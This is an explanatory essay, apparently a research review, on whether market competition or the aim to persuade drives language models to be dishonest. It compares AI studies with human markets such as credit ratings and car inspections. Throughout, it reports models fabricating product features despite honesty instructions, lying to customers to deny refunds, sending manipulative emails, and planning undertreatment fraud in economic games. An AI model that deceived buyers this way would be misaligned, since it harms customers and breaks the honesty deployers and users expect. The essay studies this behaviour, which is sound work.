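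Describing the incentive had little effect, though. In a longer version of the market, merchants revised their listings over several rounds and could watch their own reputation. Yang and colleagues told some of them in every round that claims they couldn't support would lead to complaints and lost buyers. This was true, since the penalty was already in force, but fabrication stayed near 50%. When these merchants' reputations fell, they blamed one of their own claims and resolved to drop it in between 27% and 69% of their written explanations, but they changed their listings much less than the explanations suggested. Fabrication fell much further when Yang and colleagues replaced the warning with a short note, sent only after a merchant's reputation had fallen, attributing the drop to a change the merchant had made to its listing.

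*Mechanism Design for Generative Engines* (2026) describes a similar weakness in AI search, where website owners rewrite their pages so that the search system will draw on them. In one case study, a text about video games gained claims such as "over 100 unique dinosaurs" over successive rounds, despite a prompt-based defence. A language-model judge counted four to six unsupported claims in it, compared with one under the paper's proposed incentive scheme. Because this is a single document, it doesn't show how common the problem is.

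### Filling gaps or beating rivals?

Some of the fabrication in Yang and colleagues' market might have happened even without rivals. A merchant given a list of attribute names, but true values for only some of them, may guess a missing value, such as the material, and a wrong guess counts as a fabrication. El and Zou's model may have guessed in the same way when it gave "silicone" for the watch case.

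The honesty rule limited the merchant to the attributes it had been shown, so it forbade such guesses, even correct ones, which the fabrication rate doesn't count. Filling gaps would therefore still be disobedience, but competition wouldn't be the cause.

Rivals' listings can also raise the rate of fabricated claims without giving the merchant any motive to deceive. The merchant may copy attractive attributes from them, and if two merchants sell nearly identical kettles, one listing is decent evidence about the other product. If the catalogue record is incomplete, a copied claim could be true and still count as fabricated. These errors would become more common as products became more alike, which is also when competition is most intense.

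One finding from Yang and colleagues counts against the explanation that models fabricate simply to fill gaps in the product record. They varied how many products several merchants sold in direct competition, and report that fabrication was negligible when a merchant's product was distinctive and rose sharply as the overlap grew. Merchants with distinctive products also had attributes withheld from them, so if they rarely invented the missing details, gaps alone do not cause much fabrication. However, Yang and colleagues give no figure for "negligible". A more decisive experiment would give a merchant the same partial record and honesty rule, but remove the rivals' listings and every mention of competitors.

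Comparing studies cannot replace that experiment. El and Zou's untrained models were also told to be honest, with no mention of rivals, and a judge flagged only about 1% to 2% of their sales pitches, far below 63%. But rivals are only one of several possible reasons for the gap, because the flags applied to whole pitches and the models had no list of attributes to complete.

The merchants also had few honest ways to compete. They could add claims, but they couldn't cut the price, offer a guarantee or improve the product. In a market where sellers can do those things, the same prompt might produce less fabrication, because a model told to win would have alternatives to inventing features.

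The experiment does show that invented features attract AI buyers. Yang and colleagues asked four language models to choose between an honest listing and the same listing padded with invented features. Gemma chose the padded listing 80% of the time when it had one invented feature and 90% to 99% of the time when it had several. GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini chose it at least 95% of the time, and Llama almost always chose it. In the selection arithmetic, these figures are values of $w$, the chance that a false message beats a true one, and they are far above the 60% used there as an illustration.

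The buyers could not check the features, and they might have preferred additional true features just as strongly. Even so, a deployer in such a market would gain sales by deleting the honesty instruction.

### A truthfulness instruction without rivals

Researchers studied conflicts between a model's goal and the truth before they added competitors. *AI-LieDar* (Su, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) used 60 scenarios in which a model knew something that made its goal harder to reach, such as a fault in a product it was selling. GPT-4o played a person who questioned the model over several turns. None of the six models tested, all now outdated, was fully truthful in more than about 41% of conversations.

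A model counted as "fully truthful" only if it revealed all the relevant information. GPT-4o fell short mostly by evading questions or leaving things out. It asserted something false in only 6% of conversations, compared with 30% for GPT-3.5-Turbo. Yang and colleagues count only false claims, so their rates should be compared with these false-claim rates, and their method would miss most of GPT-4o's failures to be fully truthful.

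Su and colleagues then varied the prompt in the scenarios about material gain, which included sales. Removing the passage that gave the model a reason to lie raised GPT-4o's truthfulness rate from 37.5% to 70%, and Llama-3-70B's from about 7% to 52%. Adding an instruction that made honesty "the top priority" raised GPT-4o's truthfulness by about 40%, probably meaning percentage points, since the paper uses the same figure for the effect of removing the reason to lie. Most of the other models also became more truthful, but none became reliably so.

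This instruction worked better than most of those in Yang and colleagues' market, perhaps because the prompt did not describe any other goal as the only objective. But GPT-4o's score for achieving its goal fell by as much as 15% when it was more truthful. In one conversation, though, it was truthful and still achieved its goal, which was to persuade tenants to renew their leases in a building with noisy renovations ahead. When a tenant who disliked noise asked, GPT-4o disclosed the work, offered a discount and flexible terms, and got the renewal. Unlike GPT-4o in this conversation, the merchants in Yang and colleagues' market had no discount to offer.

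Wei and colleagues' prosecutor models also had no rival, and they made about one fabricated claim per trial before training. A model can therefore break an honesty instruction without rivals, although rivals could still make it do so more often.

### When nobody asks for honesty

Several recent experiments give an agent a commercial goal but no instruction to be truthful, so they cannot show whether a model keeps following such an instruction when it has to compete. But they test newer models than Yang and colleagues did, and they show how a model behaves if its deployer leaves the instruction out.

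*Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) tested eighteen models as customer-service agents, with no rival company. The researchers first had each model answer a neutral question about what the customer was owed, to rule out ignorance. They then gave it a private objective, such as avoiding a cash refund "by any means available to you in the conversation". DeepSeek-V4-Pro made false claims in about 53% of the cases in which the customer was in the right, and Gemini-3.5-Flash did so in 36% to 39%. GPT-5.5 made none, and Claude Opus 4.8 made one in about 192 conversations.

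In a control version with no such objective, the prompt asked the models to resolve the request "accurately and per policy", and the reported rates were at most 2.1%. The incentive may not account for all of the difference, because the researchers replaced the request for accuracy when they introduced the incentive, and they did not test a prompt containing both. The check of the models' knowledge was also limited, because it covered only what the customer was entitled to. In about a third of the deceptive conversations, the model disclosed the remedy the customer was owed, and its false claim may have concerned something else, such as an invented fee or deadline.

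The researchers also ordered the models to deny customers what they were owed. GPT-5.5 still made no false claims, while Gemini-2.5-Flash lied in about 87% of cases, compared with 9–16% under the incentive alone. A deployer's ability to delete an honesty instruction may matter little for a model like GPT-5.5, at least when the lie would deny customers something they are clearly owed. Such a model might still embellish a product listing, which is less obviously wrong.

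Huan, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Lie?*, studied an alternative to instructions. In settings that included a simulated salesperson, they identified patterns in Llama-3.1-8B's internal activity that accompany lying. Adjusting that activity directly gave a better trade-off between honesty and sales success. A deployer could use such a method to make a model more honest, but could also use it to make the model lie more to increase sales.

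Agents were not candid even without competitors for a sale. *Used Car Salesbots?* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026) had one buyer and one seller haggle over groceries, with one of them knowing both sides' price limits. The better-informed agents, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, averaged between 1.0 and 1.3 on a scale where 0 meant outright lies, 1 meant misleading but technically true statements and 4 meant full candour. These scores concern what the agents told each other about their own price limits, and people who haggle expect some bluffing about that.

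*Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (Li, Acquisti and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that ran competing vending-machine businesses for a simulated year, typically four at a time. They were told to be profitable and given no guidance on conduct. The researchers classified 12.6% of the 2,583 emails between agents as misaligned, meaning that they contained false claims, manipulation, collusion or threats. False claims, which the researchers could check against the simulator's records, were the most common type. The odds of an agent sending a misaligned email were 1.58 times as high when its stock was low and 1.65 times as high when it had just received one. The agents were deceiving competitors, so the study does not show whether they would have been more honest with customers.

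Tang and colleagues' tool market is the closest to Yang and colleagues' listings, and it uses current models. Ten sellers at a time rewrote the descriptions of real data-collection tools, and they could see each other's descriptions and how often buyers had chosen each tool. Their only instruction was to get selected more often. On the Amazon market, which had twelve possible data fields, sellers running on Gemini 3.8 Flash ended up with an average of 4.7 claims per description that their own sample output contradicted. The other four seller models each averaged at most 0.8.

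With the same incentive and information, the choice of model made at least a fivefold difference. A model family's record in one setting also doesn't reliably carry over to another. A DeepSeek model was among the four restrained sellers in the tool market, but DeepSeek-V4-Pro had the highest rate of false claims in customer service. To know whether an honesty instruction will hold, a deployer would have to test its own model in its own market with the instruction in the prompt.

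## Is competition the cause, or the aim of persuading people?

A company with no rivals still wants to persuade people to buy. It could have a model write two pitches for its only product, ask a panel of shoppers which they prefer, and train the model on the winner. El and Zou used essentially this procedure, and their study has no condition without a contest. A monopolist that did the same might well end up with the same invented claim about silicone. The falsehoods could therefore come from rivalry between sellers or from the aim of persuading people.

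If competition causes the dishonesty, changing the market could make models more honest. If the aim of persuading people causes it, a market with a single seller would have the same problem, and the developer would have to change what training rewards.

### What a test of competition needs

A test of competition's effect on honesty changes only the number of rivals or how closely their products compete, and includes a market with a single seller. The product facts, the honesty instruction, the goal and the reward for a sale stay the same.

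The answer may differ from market to market. Suppose a false claim wins $N$ customers who would otherwise have bought nothing and $S$ customers who would otherwise have bought from a rival. If the seller earns a margin $m$ on each customer and expects the lie to cost it $c$ in penalties and lost trust, lying pays when

$$m(N + S) > c.$$

A monopolist has no rival to take customers from, so $S = 0$, but it still gains from lying if $N$ is large. Watch cases are optional purchases, so a persuasive falsehood could bring in many new buyers. By contrast, if the law requires every driver to have a car inspected, $N$ is zero, so a garage can gain customers by pleasing drivers only if it has a rival to take them from. But competition doesn't always make lying more profitable, because it usually lowers $m$ too.

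None of the main language-model studies runs the full test.

| Study | What the researchers mainly varied | Rivals |
|---|---|---|
| El and Zou | Training on an audience's choices | Always two texts |
| Wei and colleagues | Training, the juror's starting belief, the prompt | None |
| Ying and colleagues | Whether bidders revised their own instructions | Always two bidders |
| Tang and colleagues | The model that wrote the listings | Ten sellers at a time |
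| Yang and colleagues | Honesty wording, sales pressure, overlap between products | Several merchants, in closer or looser competition |

Yang and colleagues come closest to showing that competition is the cause. Fabrication in their market rose as products became more alike, but they never removed the rivals altogether. Wei and colleagues' results support the other explanation, that the aim of persuading people is the cause. Training greatly increased fabrication by their prosecutor models, even though the models faced no opponent.

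### Persuasion without a rival

A much larger study, from politics, tested persuasion without competition. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 adults in the UK discussed political issues with one of 19 language models. The model tried to move each participant toward a set position on one of 707 issues, and nobody argued the other side. Participants rated their agreement on a 100-point scale before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. A control group had no persuasive conversation.

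The researchers gave the models one of eight prompts at random. The basic prompt told the model only to be as persuasive as it could, and it shifted opinion by 8.3 points relative to the control group. A prompt that emphasised facts and evidence shifted it most, by 10.6 points. The researchers used language models and professional fact-checkers to assess 466,769 claims from the conversations. Where a prompting or training method made the models more persuasive, it also systematically made their claims less accurate.

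Participants did not necessarily find false claims more convincing than true ones. One version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation with the facts-and-evidence prompt and fewer than 10 with the others. Across the prompts, each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. A model that makes so many claims may run out of true ones. Even if accuracy stayed at, say, 80%, going from 10 claims to 25 would raise the number of false ones from two to five. Falsehood could then spread because it tends to accompany something persuasive, as Soubki and colleagues describe.

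One of the training methods resembles El and Zou's contest between drafts. At each turn the model drafted at least twelve replies, and a second model, trained on 56,283 earlier conversations, picked the one it predicted would be most persuasive. This raised the persuasiveness of open models by 2.3 points on average, and it made a small Llama model about as persuasive as a version of GPT-4o. Training models to imitate the 9,000 most persuasive earlier conversations, which is closer to El and Zou's rejection fine-tuning, did not make them significantly more persuasive. In both studies the drafts compete with each other, which a company can arrange even if it has no competitors.

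Hackenburg and colleagues show that pressure to persuade can reduce accuracy on its own, but not what an opponent would add. A rival campaign might expose the false claims, or it might respond with more false claims. The basic prompt also didn't ask for honesty, so the experiment doesn't test whether models follow an instruction to be honest. The models date from May 2025 or earlier, but the pressure applies at least as much to newer ones. For example, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) compared AI with elite debaters, including four world champions.

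### When a third rating agency grew

In some human markets, the number or strength of rivals changed while the job stayed the same. One is the market for credit ratings, which grade how likely a borrower is to repay. Two agencies, Moody's and Standard & Poor's (S&P), long dominated it. Then a third agency, Fitch, increased its share of corporate bond ratings in the median industry from less than a tenth in 1997 to about a third in 2007.

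Agencies used to charge the investors who read their ratings. In the early 1970s, around the time cheap photocopying made ratings easy to share, most switched to charging the companies they rate. A company wants a high rating because it makes borrowing cheaper, whether or not the rating is accurate.

Fitch grew much faster in some industries than in others, and Becker and Milbourn (2011), in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, used these differences to estimate the effect of competition from 1995 to 2006. In real estate, for example, Fitch's average share rose from 17% in the first half of the period to 42% in the second, while in air, water and road transport it rose only from 12% to 15%. They looked at how the ratings from Moody's and S&P changed within each industry, after removing changes common to all industries in a given year. As Fitch's share increased, the older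 agencies' ratings got worse on three measures:

- Ratings rose. An increase of 14 percentage points in Fitch's share went with a one-step upgrade, such as from A− to A, for about one firm in five. With controls for each firm's finances and fixed characteristics, the figure was one in nine and the evidence was weaker.
- Ratings said less about what bonds were worth. Going from the 25th to the 75th percentile of Fitch's share weakened the link between ratings and bond yields by a third.
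- Ratings became worse at predicting default. In one version of the analysis, when competition was low, firms that S&P rated as risky ("speculative grade") were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as firms it rated as safe ("investment grade"). When competition was high, they were only 2.2 times as likely.

Fitch did not choose its industries at random, so something other than competition might explain these patterns. Becker and Milbourn found no sign that Fitch grew faster where borrowing or profits were rising. Fitch was not just picking strong borrowers either, since the bonds it rated tended to have slightly lower ratings from the other two agencies. Accounting figures predicted defaults just as well in the industries where Fitch grew, so defaults don't seem to have been harder to foresee there.

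The causal claim is still open to question. *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (2015) re-examined it with more controls for factors that might affect both Fitch's market share and ratings. *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality* found that S&P and Moody's gave governments higher ratings after Fitch gained share, but lower ones after another agency, DBRS, did. Becker and Milbourn also cite a study of insurance companies' ratings, which improved when a second agency entered a market that had only one.

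Their own explanation is that competition makes a good reputation less valuable. Suppose an agency gains $g$ today by inflating a rating, investors find out after $T$ years, and the agency then loses the profit $\pi$ it would have earned in every later year. If it values a dollar next year at $\delta$ dollars today, honesty pays when

$$g < \frac{\delta^{T}\pi}{1-\delta}.$$

A new rival reduces $\pi$, so the agency has less to lose. Slow feedback has the same effect because it makes $T$ large, and feedback on ratings is often slow because many bonds mature ten or twenty years after agencies rate them. The agencies already wanted to please the companies that paid them before Fitch grew, so if Becker and Milbourn are right, increased competition caused the decline in rating quality.

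### Garages that pass cars that should fail

Vehicle inspections are a simpler case, because nearly every driver wants to pass and a false pass is easy to define. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) analysed 28 million emissions tests from 11,423 licensed garages in New York State between 2007 and 2010. The state fixes the price of a test, so garages can compete by being lenient but not by charging less. Drivers who failed were 11% less likely to return to the same garage the next year.

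Each additional garage within 0.2 miles raised the chance of passing by about 0.09 percentage points, from an average of 93%, or roughly one extra pass for every hundred failures. An effect this small could easily come from other differences between crowded and quiet areas, so Bennett and colleagues checked whether it appeared only where garages compete for customers. City governments, universities and utilities run garages that test only their own vehicles and so have no customers to lose. Pass rates at these garages did not rise with the number of garages nearby.

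The test's rules made it easier to hide faults in older cars. A mechanic can hide a fault by clearing the car's computer, but this also resets indicators that show whether the car has checked itself since. Cars from model years 1996 to 2000 could pass with two indicators unset, while newer cars could have only one. An extra nearby garage raised the older cars' pass rate by about 0.25 points and had almost no effect on the newer cars' rate. If competition only encouraged better repairs, the newer cars' pass rate should have risen too.

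In *Competition and Misconduct in Certification Markets*, Barahona, Montero and Skorin (2026) argue that the New York effect is small because the market was already competitive. They studied Chile, where the government decides how many firms may inspect cars in each local market, and about half the markets have only one. They used more than 15 million inspections of older vehicles to follow the same vehicles and firms before and after a new competitor entered.

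The entry of a new competitor raised the existing firms' pass rate by nearly ten percentage points. On the emissions part of the inspection, the pass rate rose by about five points from a base of 90%, so firms failed about half as many polluting cars as before. Air pollution at nearby monitoring stations rose by about 20%. Entry had the largest effect when it ended a monopoly, and further competitors added little. When Barahona and colleagues applied the New York method to Santiago, which already had several competitors, they found almost no effect.

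The Chilean study comes close to the test that language-model research lacks, because the same firms did the same job under the same rules before and after a rival appeared. The government mostly added firms where the number of vehicles was growing, so the markets that gained rivals were not a random sample, but following individual vehicles removes much of that problem. If most of the harm among AI sellers also comes with the first rival, a study comparing two sellers with ten would show little difference, and researchers might wrongly conclude that competition doesn't matter.

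### Forty-five experiments on one question

Experimenters can assign competition at random, but the result depends heavily on how they design the experiment. Huber, Dreber and colleagues (2023), in *Competition and moral behavior*, asked research teams around the world to design an online experiment on whether competition affects moral behaviour. They drew 50 of the 95 designs at random and ran the 45 that the teams completed, with 18,123 participants. In each experiment, they randomly assigned participants to a competitive version or a control version.

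On average, competition made behaviour worse by 0.086 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.027 to 0.144), which is a very small effect. If behaviour follows a bell curve, a randomly chosen competitor would behave worse than a randomly chosen person from the control group about 52% of the time.

Huber and colleagues estimate that the true effect varied between designs with a standard deviation of 0.169, which is larger than the average effect. If the effects follow a bell curve, competition would improve behaviour in about three designs out of ten. The half of the designs that other teams rated more highly showed no clear effect. Each simulated AI market is also a single design, with its own prompt, audience and scoring rule, so one study cannot establish how competition affects language models in general.

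In one of the 45 experiments, participants solved puzzles, reported how many they had solved, and earned £0.10 for each. In the competitive version, they earned another £0.70 if they reported more than a randomly chosen opponent. Extra lying could come from having an opponent or from having more money at stake. Offering the same £0.70 for reaching a fixed score would separate the two effects. An experiment with AI sellers needs a similar control, in which a lone seller has just as much to gain from a sale.

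### Why rivals copy each other

Shleifer argues that business owners pay less for ethical conduct when their incomes fall, so misconduct can spread even if nobody becomes greedier. If one firm saves money by hiring children or bribing a tax official and then lowers its prices, some competitors may have to do the same to survive. Bribes that reduce a firm's taxes spread especially easily because the firm and the official both gain, so neither has a reason to report the other. Much the same is true of a driver and a lenient garage.

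One of Shleifer's examples involves misleading claims. During the technology-stock bubble, companies that exaggerated their earnings could raise money more cheaply and use their overpriced shares to buy other companies. A company that reported honestly risked being bought by one of them. Bennett and colleagues extend the argument to misconduct that customers want, which can spread even when it doesn't lower the firm's costs.

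A language model has no income to give up, so in this account its deployer makes the choice. A deployer with healthy profits can afford to keep an honesty instruction that loses it some sales, while a struggling one may delete it. Shleifer similarly argues that protests may persuade Nike not to use child labour because its brand earns it extra profit, but are less likely to work on a company that is barely surviving.

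He doubts that markets will correct the problem by themselves, since honest firms may fail before customers find out who was cheating. He is optimistic about the long run because competition makes societies richer, and richer societies are willing to pay more for ethical conduct, both as customers and through law enforcement. He also expects their moral views to become less tribal and to put more weight on cooperation. These changes could improve consumer protection over decades, but they give no reason to expect that adding a seller to a particular market today will make the claims there more accurate.

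### Who pays, and who can tell

In the human markets that rivalry made less honest, the people paying wanted the false answer. Companies pay for credit ratings and want high ones, while the investors who depend on the ratings read them for free. Drivers pay for emissions inspections and want to pass, while everyone nearby breathes the exhaust. The puzzle experiment was different because the experimenters paid participants according to what they reported, whether or not it was true.

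El and Zou's shoppers had no reason to want a false description of a watch case, but they couldn't detect one. Giving such buyers a way to check would make lying riskier for the seller. It would deter much less lying in the emissions market, where the driver may already know that the car should have failed. Someone who wants a chatbot to agree with them is more like the driver than the shopper.

Competition may work better when the people who rely on the information also pay for it and can soon check it. Becker and Milbourn contrast credit ratings with stock analysts' work, where Hong and Kacperczyk found that competition had positive effects. Investors who use analysts' recommendations pay for them indirectly, and analysts' short-term forecasts soon prove right or wrong.

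## What happens when buyers cannot judge what they were sold?

Much expert advice, unlike a stock analyst's forecast, never proves right or wrong. A driver whose car starts again after a repair knows the repair worked, but not whether the car needed a new engine or only some oil. Michael Darby and Edi Karni introduced the term "credence good" for such services in 1973. *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006) brought the theory together in one model, which shows when an expert has reason to be honest with a customer who cannot check.

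### Three ways to cheat

In the model, a buyer has either a small problem or a big one and doesn't know which. An expert can tell them apart. The expert's minor treatment fixes only small problems, while the major treatment costs more to provide and fixes both. An expert can cheat in three ways:

- Undertreatment means providing the minor treatment for a big problem. The buyer pays and still has the problem.
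- Overtreatment means providing the major treatment for a small problem. The problem goes away, at a needless cost.
- Overcharging means providing the minor treatment and billing for the major one.

A chatbot that answers a difficult tax question with a generic paragraph undertreats its user, meaning it gives less help than the user needs. A company that bills for a larger language model than the one it ran is overcharging.

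Undertreatment is the only kind of fraud the buyer is sure to notice, because the other two leave him with a working car and a larger bill. There is some evidence that experts take advantage of this. Dulleck and Kerschbamer cite a Swiss study in which the average person was a third more likely to have one of seven major operations than a physician or a member of a physician's family.

Two rules limit how an expert can cheat a buyer. Under verifiability, the buyer can see which treatment the expert provided, so the expert cannot charge for a different one. For example, a mechanic who hands over the old part cannot easily bill for a replacement they never made. Under liability, the expert must solve the buyer's problem, which rules out undertreatment but still allows overtreatment and overcharging.

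### Working out the prices

Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter (2011), in *The Economics of Credence Goods*, had 936 students play the model as a game, and Erlei and Meub reused the game's numbers for language models. Four experts compete for four buyers. Each buyer has a 50% chance of having a big problem. A solved problem is worth 10 to the buyer, and an unsolved one is worth nothing. The minor treatment costs the expert 2 and the major treatment 6.

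Each expert posts two whole-number prices, $p_L$ for the minor treatment and $p_H$ for the major one. A buyer sees every expert's prices and either picks an expert or stays out of the market and keeps 1.6. Buyers who pick an expert must accept the treatment and pay the bill. In Erlei and Meub's version, an expert without customers earns nothing.

With no rules, an expert who cares only about money always provides the minor treatment and charges for the major one, earning $p_H - 2$ whatever the problem. A buyer who foresees this expects

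$$\tfrac{1}{2}(10 - p_H) + \tfrac{1}{2}(0 - p_H) = 5 - p_H.$$

Entering the market is worthwhile for buyers only if they earn at least 1.6 on average, so the highest whole-number price they will accept is 3. Experts won't charge less, because a price of 2 only covers their cost. At a price of 3, the buyer earns 2 on average and the expert earns 1 per customer, for a total income of $4 \times (2 + 1) = 12$.

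Under verifiability, the expert earns a markup (price minus cost) of $p_L - 2$ on the minor treatment and $p_H - 6$ on the major one. A buyer can compare the two markups to see which treatment the expert would rather sell.

- If the major treatment has the higher markup, the expert always provides it. The lowest profitable price is 7, which leaves the buyer $10 - 7 = 3$.
- If the minor treatment has the higher markup, the expert always provides that. The lowest profitable price is 3, which leaves the buyer $5 - 3 = 2$ on average.
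- If the markups are equal, the expert gains nothing from providing the wrong treatment. At prices of 3 and 7, the problem always gets solved and the buyer pays 5 on average, which leaves 5.

Buyers who work this out all choose an expert who charges the same markup on both treatments, and competition pushes the prices down to 3 and 7. Total income is $4 \times (5 + 1) = 24$, the most the market can produce, because a solved problem is worth 10 and the right treatment costs 4 on average.

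Under liability, the expert solves every problem and always charges $p_H$, earning $p_H - 4$ on average. Competition lowers this price to 5, so the buyer earns 5, the expert earns 1, and total income is again 24. Buyers with small problems overpay, but this only transfers money to the expert, and the buyers expected it.

### What competition adds

The same arithmetic gives the prices that a lone expert would charge the same four buyers.

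| Rule | Lone expert | Four experts | What the buyer gets | Total income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 3 | Always the minor treatment | 12 |
| Verifiability | 6 or 10 | 3 or 7 | The right treatment, correctly billed | 24 |
| Liability | 8 | 5 | A solved problem, billed as a big one | 24 |

In this theory, verifiability makes experts honest, and competition mainly determines who benefits. Under verifiability, even a lone expert posts equal markups, because honest service creates the most value and the expert can keep most of it. When experts compete, any expert whose prices create a reason to cheat loses every customer to one with equal markups. Competition also raises the buyer's average income from 2 to 5.

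With no rules, no expert can make a believable promise, so competition can't lead to honest service. It could only lower the price of the fraud, and only if prices weren't limited to whole numbers. With prices in hundredths, a lone expert would charge 3.40 and rivals would push the price towards 2, but no expert would ever fix a big problem.

Hu and Lei (2023), in *Credibility in Credence Goods Markets*, reach a similar conclusion about a single expert whom a monitor sometimes forces to report a diagnosis truthfully. When the expert sets the prices, more monitoring generally doesn't help the client. If monitoring is strong enough, the expert chooses a fully informative test but charges so much that the client gains nothing. By the same logic, a perfectly truthful AI adviser with no competitors might benefit its owner far more than its users.

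The equal-markup argument assumes that buyers know what each treatment costs the expert, which Dulleck and Kerschbamer admit is a very strong assumption. It also assumes that experts are honest when they have nothing to gain from cheating, and that buyers know this. Dulleck and Kerschbamer note that a slight feeling of guilt would be enough to make experts honest in that case. For a language model, an honesty instruction might be enough, since obeying it would lose no money at equal markups.

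The basic model also leaves out return visits. In *Doing Less for More*, Xu, Lim and colleagues (2025) add them and find that experts can use undertreatment to sell twice. The customer accepts a cheap repair, it fails, and the customer returns to the same expert because finding another takes effort. Customers can become worse off as the share of honest experts rises, because they accept recommendations more readily and the remaining dishonest experts exploit this.

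### GPT-5.1 on both sides of the market

Erlei and Meub had OpenAI's GPT-5.1, a model from November 2025, play every expert and every buyer. They gave the experts either no stated objective or one of three: to maximise their own payoff, to care only about fairness between themselves and the buyer, or to maximise the two players' total payoff. Each expert decided in advance how it would treat all four buyers, so the researchers could see planned fraud even when nobody bought.

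The researchers first ran 600 one-shot markets, 50 for each combination of rule and objective. Most of the markets without liability collapsed, and in five of those eight combinations, no buyer approached an expert.

With no rules, experts that had no objective charged an average of 5 for the minor treatment and 8 for the major one, while self-interested experts charged 5 and 7. Both groups always planned to provide the minor treatment and charge for the major one. Buyers who foresaw this would have expected to lose 3 with the first group and 2 with the second, so they were right to stay away.

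Buyers did worse at interpreting prices under verifiability. Experts with no objective charged 4 and 7, which gave them a reason to undertreat because the markup was higher on the minor treatment. Every buyer still bought, although their expected income from buying was 1 and they could have kept 1.6 by not buying. Self-interested experts charged 5 and 9, and no buyer approached them. Those prices had equal markups, so cheating would have earned the experts nothing extra. The theory assumes that experts are honest in that case, but the GPT-5.1 experts planned widespread fraud.

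Liability brought every buyer into the market, whatever the experts' objective. But self-interested experts and experts with no objective charged 8, the price a lone expert would charge, rather than the competitive price of 5.

The other two objectives nearly eliminated planned fraud, apart from some overtreatment by experts told to be fair. Experts told to maximise the total payoff also attracted nearly every buyer by charging very low prices. Under verifiability they charged 3 for the major treatment, which cost them 6, and a real business could not survive on those prices.

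### Sixteen rounds

Erlei and Meub then had the same agents interact for 16 rounds without liability. Sellers cut their prices within a few rounds, and most buyers were soon entering the market. The table compares these markets with the students' markets. In all of them, buyers chose among four sellers and could not recognise a seller from an earlier round. Undertreatment is the share of buyers with big problems who bought and received only the minor treatment.

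| Sellers | Undertreatment, no rules | Undertreatment, verifiability | Price paid, no rules | Price paid, verifiability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 73% | 53% | 5.35 | 5.19 |
| GPT-5.1, no objective | 99.8% | 100% | 4.66 | 2.70 |
| GPT-5.1, own payoff | 100% | 97% | 3.95 | 2.67 |
| GPT-5.1, fairness | 1.7% | 0.2% | 4.37 | 5.80 |
| GPT-5.1, total payoff | 6.4% | 3.3% | 3.43 | 4.27 |

When experts were self-interested or had no objective, the market settled at a price near 3 with almost no major treatments, although verifiability should have produced honest treatment at prices of 3 and 7. This result is close to what theory predicts with no rules at all. It happened largely because buyers entered once prices were low enough and ignored the markups, so experts had no reason to keep the markups equal.

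By the time buyers were paying about 2.70 for the minor treatment, experts with no objective were offering the major treatment for about 5.50, which is less than it cost them. At that price, an expert loses money on every big problem it treats honestly. Obeying an instruction to be honest would cost the expert nothing if both treatments had the same markup, but it becomes expensive when competition pushes the price of the major treatment below its cost.

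Buyers who follow prices also concentrate among fewer experts. With no rules and no objective, experts who had at least one customer had about three of the four buyers on average, compared with one and a half among the students.

Erlei and Meub ran another version in which buyers could recognise experts they had used before, but buyers barely punished fraud. With no rules, undertreatment by experts given no objective fell from 99.8% to 87%, and self-interested experts still undertreated every buyer with a big problem. Buyers learned only from their own experience, so the experiment does not test the effect of public ratings.

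Erlei and Meub also report that verifiability often lowered incomes, but their comparisons are unreliable because the mix of big and small problems appears to have differed between conditions. If half of all problems are big and experts always provide the minor treatment, a market should earn no more than 12 per round on average. The self-interested experts' markets earned about 15 with no rules, which is possible only if about seven in ten of their customers had small problems. For experts with no objective, the same calculation suggests that about six in ten customers had small problems with no rules, but only four in ten did under verifiability. With an even mix of problems, the same trades would have earned slightly more under verifiability than with no rules.

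The effect of the objectives on undertreatment is far too large for the mix of problems to explain. Experts told to be fair were still not fully honest. They gave the major treatment to 26% of their customers with small problems when there were no rules, and to 39% under verifiability. At prices of about 4 for the minor treatment and 6.5 for the major one, treating a small problem correctly leaves the buyer with 6 and the expert with 2, while overtreating it leaves the buyer with 3.5 and the expert with 0.5. Overtreatment makes both poorer but narrows the gap between them, so it may have been an attempt at fairness.

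Erlei and Meub never told an expert to be truthful, so their results don't show how well GPT-5.1 follows an honesty instruction. Asking a model to care about the total payoff changes its goal, whereas an honesty instruction usually keeps the goal of making money and restricts how the model may pursue it. The prompt also told the models to pretend to be participants, stay in character and find a strategy, which may have encouraged them to treat fraud as a legitimate move in a game.

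The simulations also always used four experts, so they cannot show whether the experts would have cheated just as much without rivals.

### Students with and without a choice of seller

Dulleck and colleagues did vary competition. In some of their markets, the computer randomly paired each buyer with one seller every round, and the buyer could only accept that seller's prices or stay out. In others, buyers chose among four sellers. The costs, the value of a solved problem and the rules were the same in both kinds of market. Sellers with no customers also received 1.6, unlike the experts in the language-model version.

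| Rule | Buyers who traded | Undertreatment | Price paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45% → 73% | 53% → 73% | 7.08 → 5.35 |
| Verifiability | 50% → 88% | 60% → 53% | 6.44 → 5.19 |
| Liability | 82% → 99% | Impossible | 7.77 → 5.42 |

In each cell, the figure before the arrow is for buyers with one seller and the figure after it is for buyers with four. Competition brought more buyers into the market and cut prices by about a quarter on average, but Dulleck and colleagues conclude that it had no overall effect on fraud.

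The experiment gives better evidence that competition didn't reduce fraud than that it didn't increase it. With no rules, undertreatment was 20 percentage points higher with competition. The difference was not statistically significant, but with only twelve groups of eight students without competition and six with it, the experiment could easily have missed a real increase. When buyers could verify which treatment they had received, competition raised overtreatment from 5% to 13%, a statistically significant increase.

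Liability worked much as the theory predicts, but verifiability hardly helped unless buyers could also choose their seller. When buyers couldn't choose, only about 4% of price pairs had equal markups, and about 95% gave the seller a reason to undertreat. The most common pair was 6 and 8, which gives each side 3 on average if the seller is honest. Students seem to have cared more about offering a seemingly even split than about making honesty credible.

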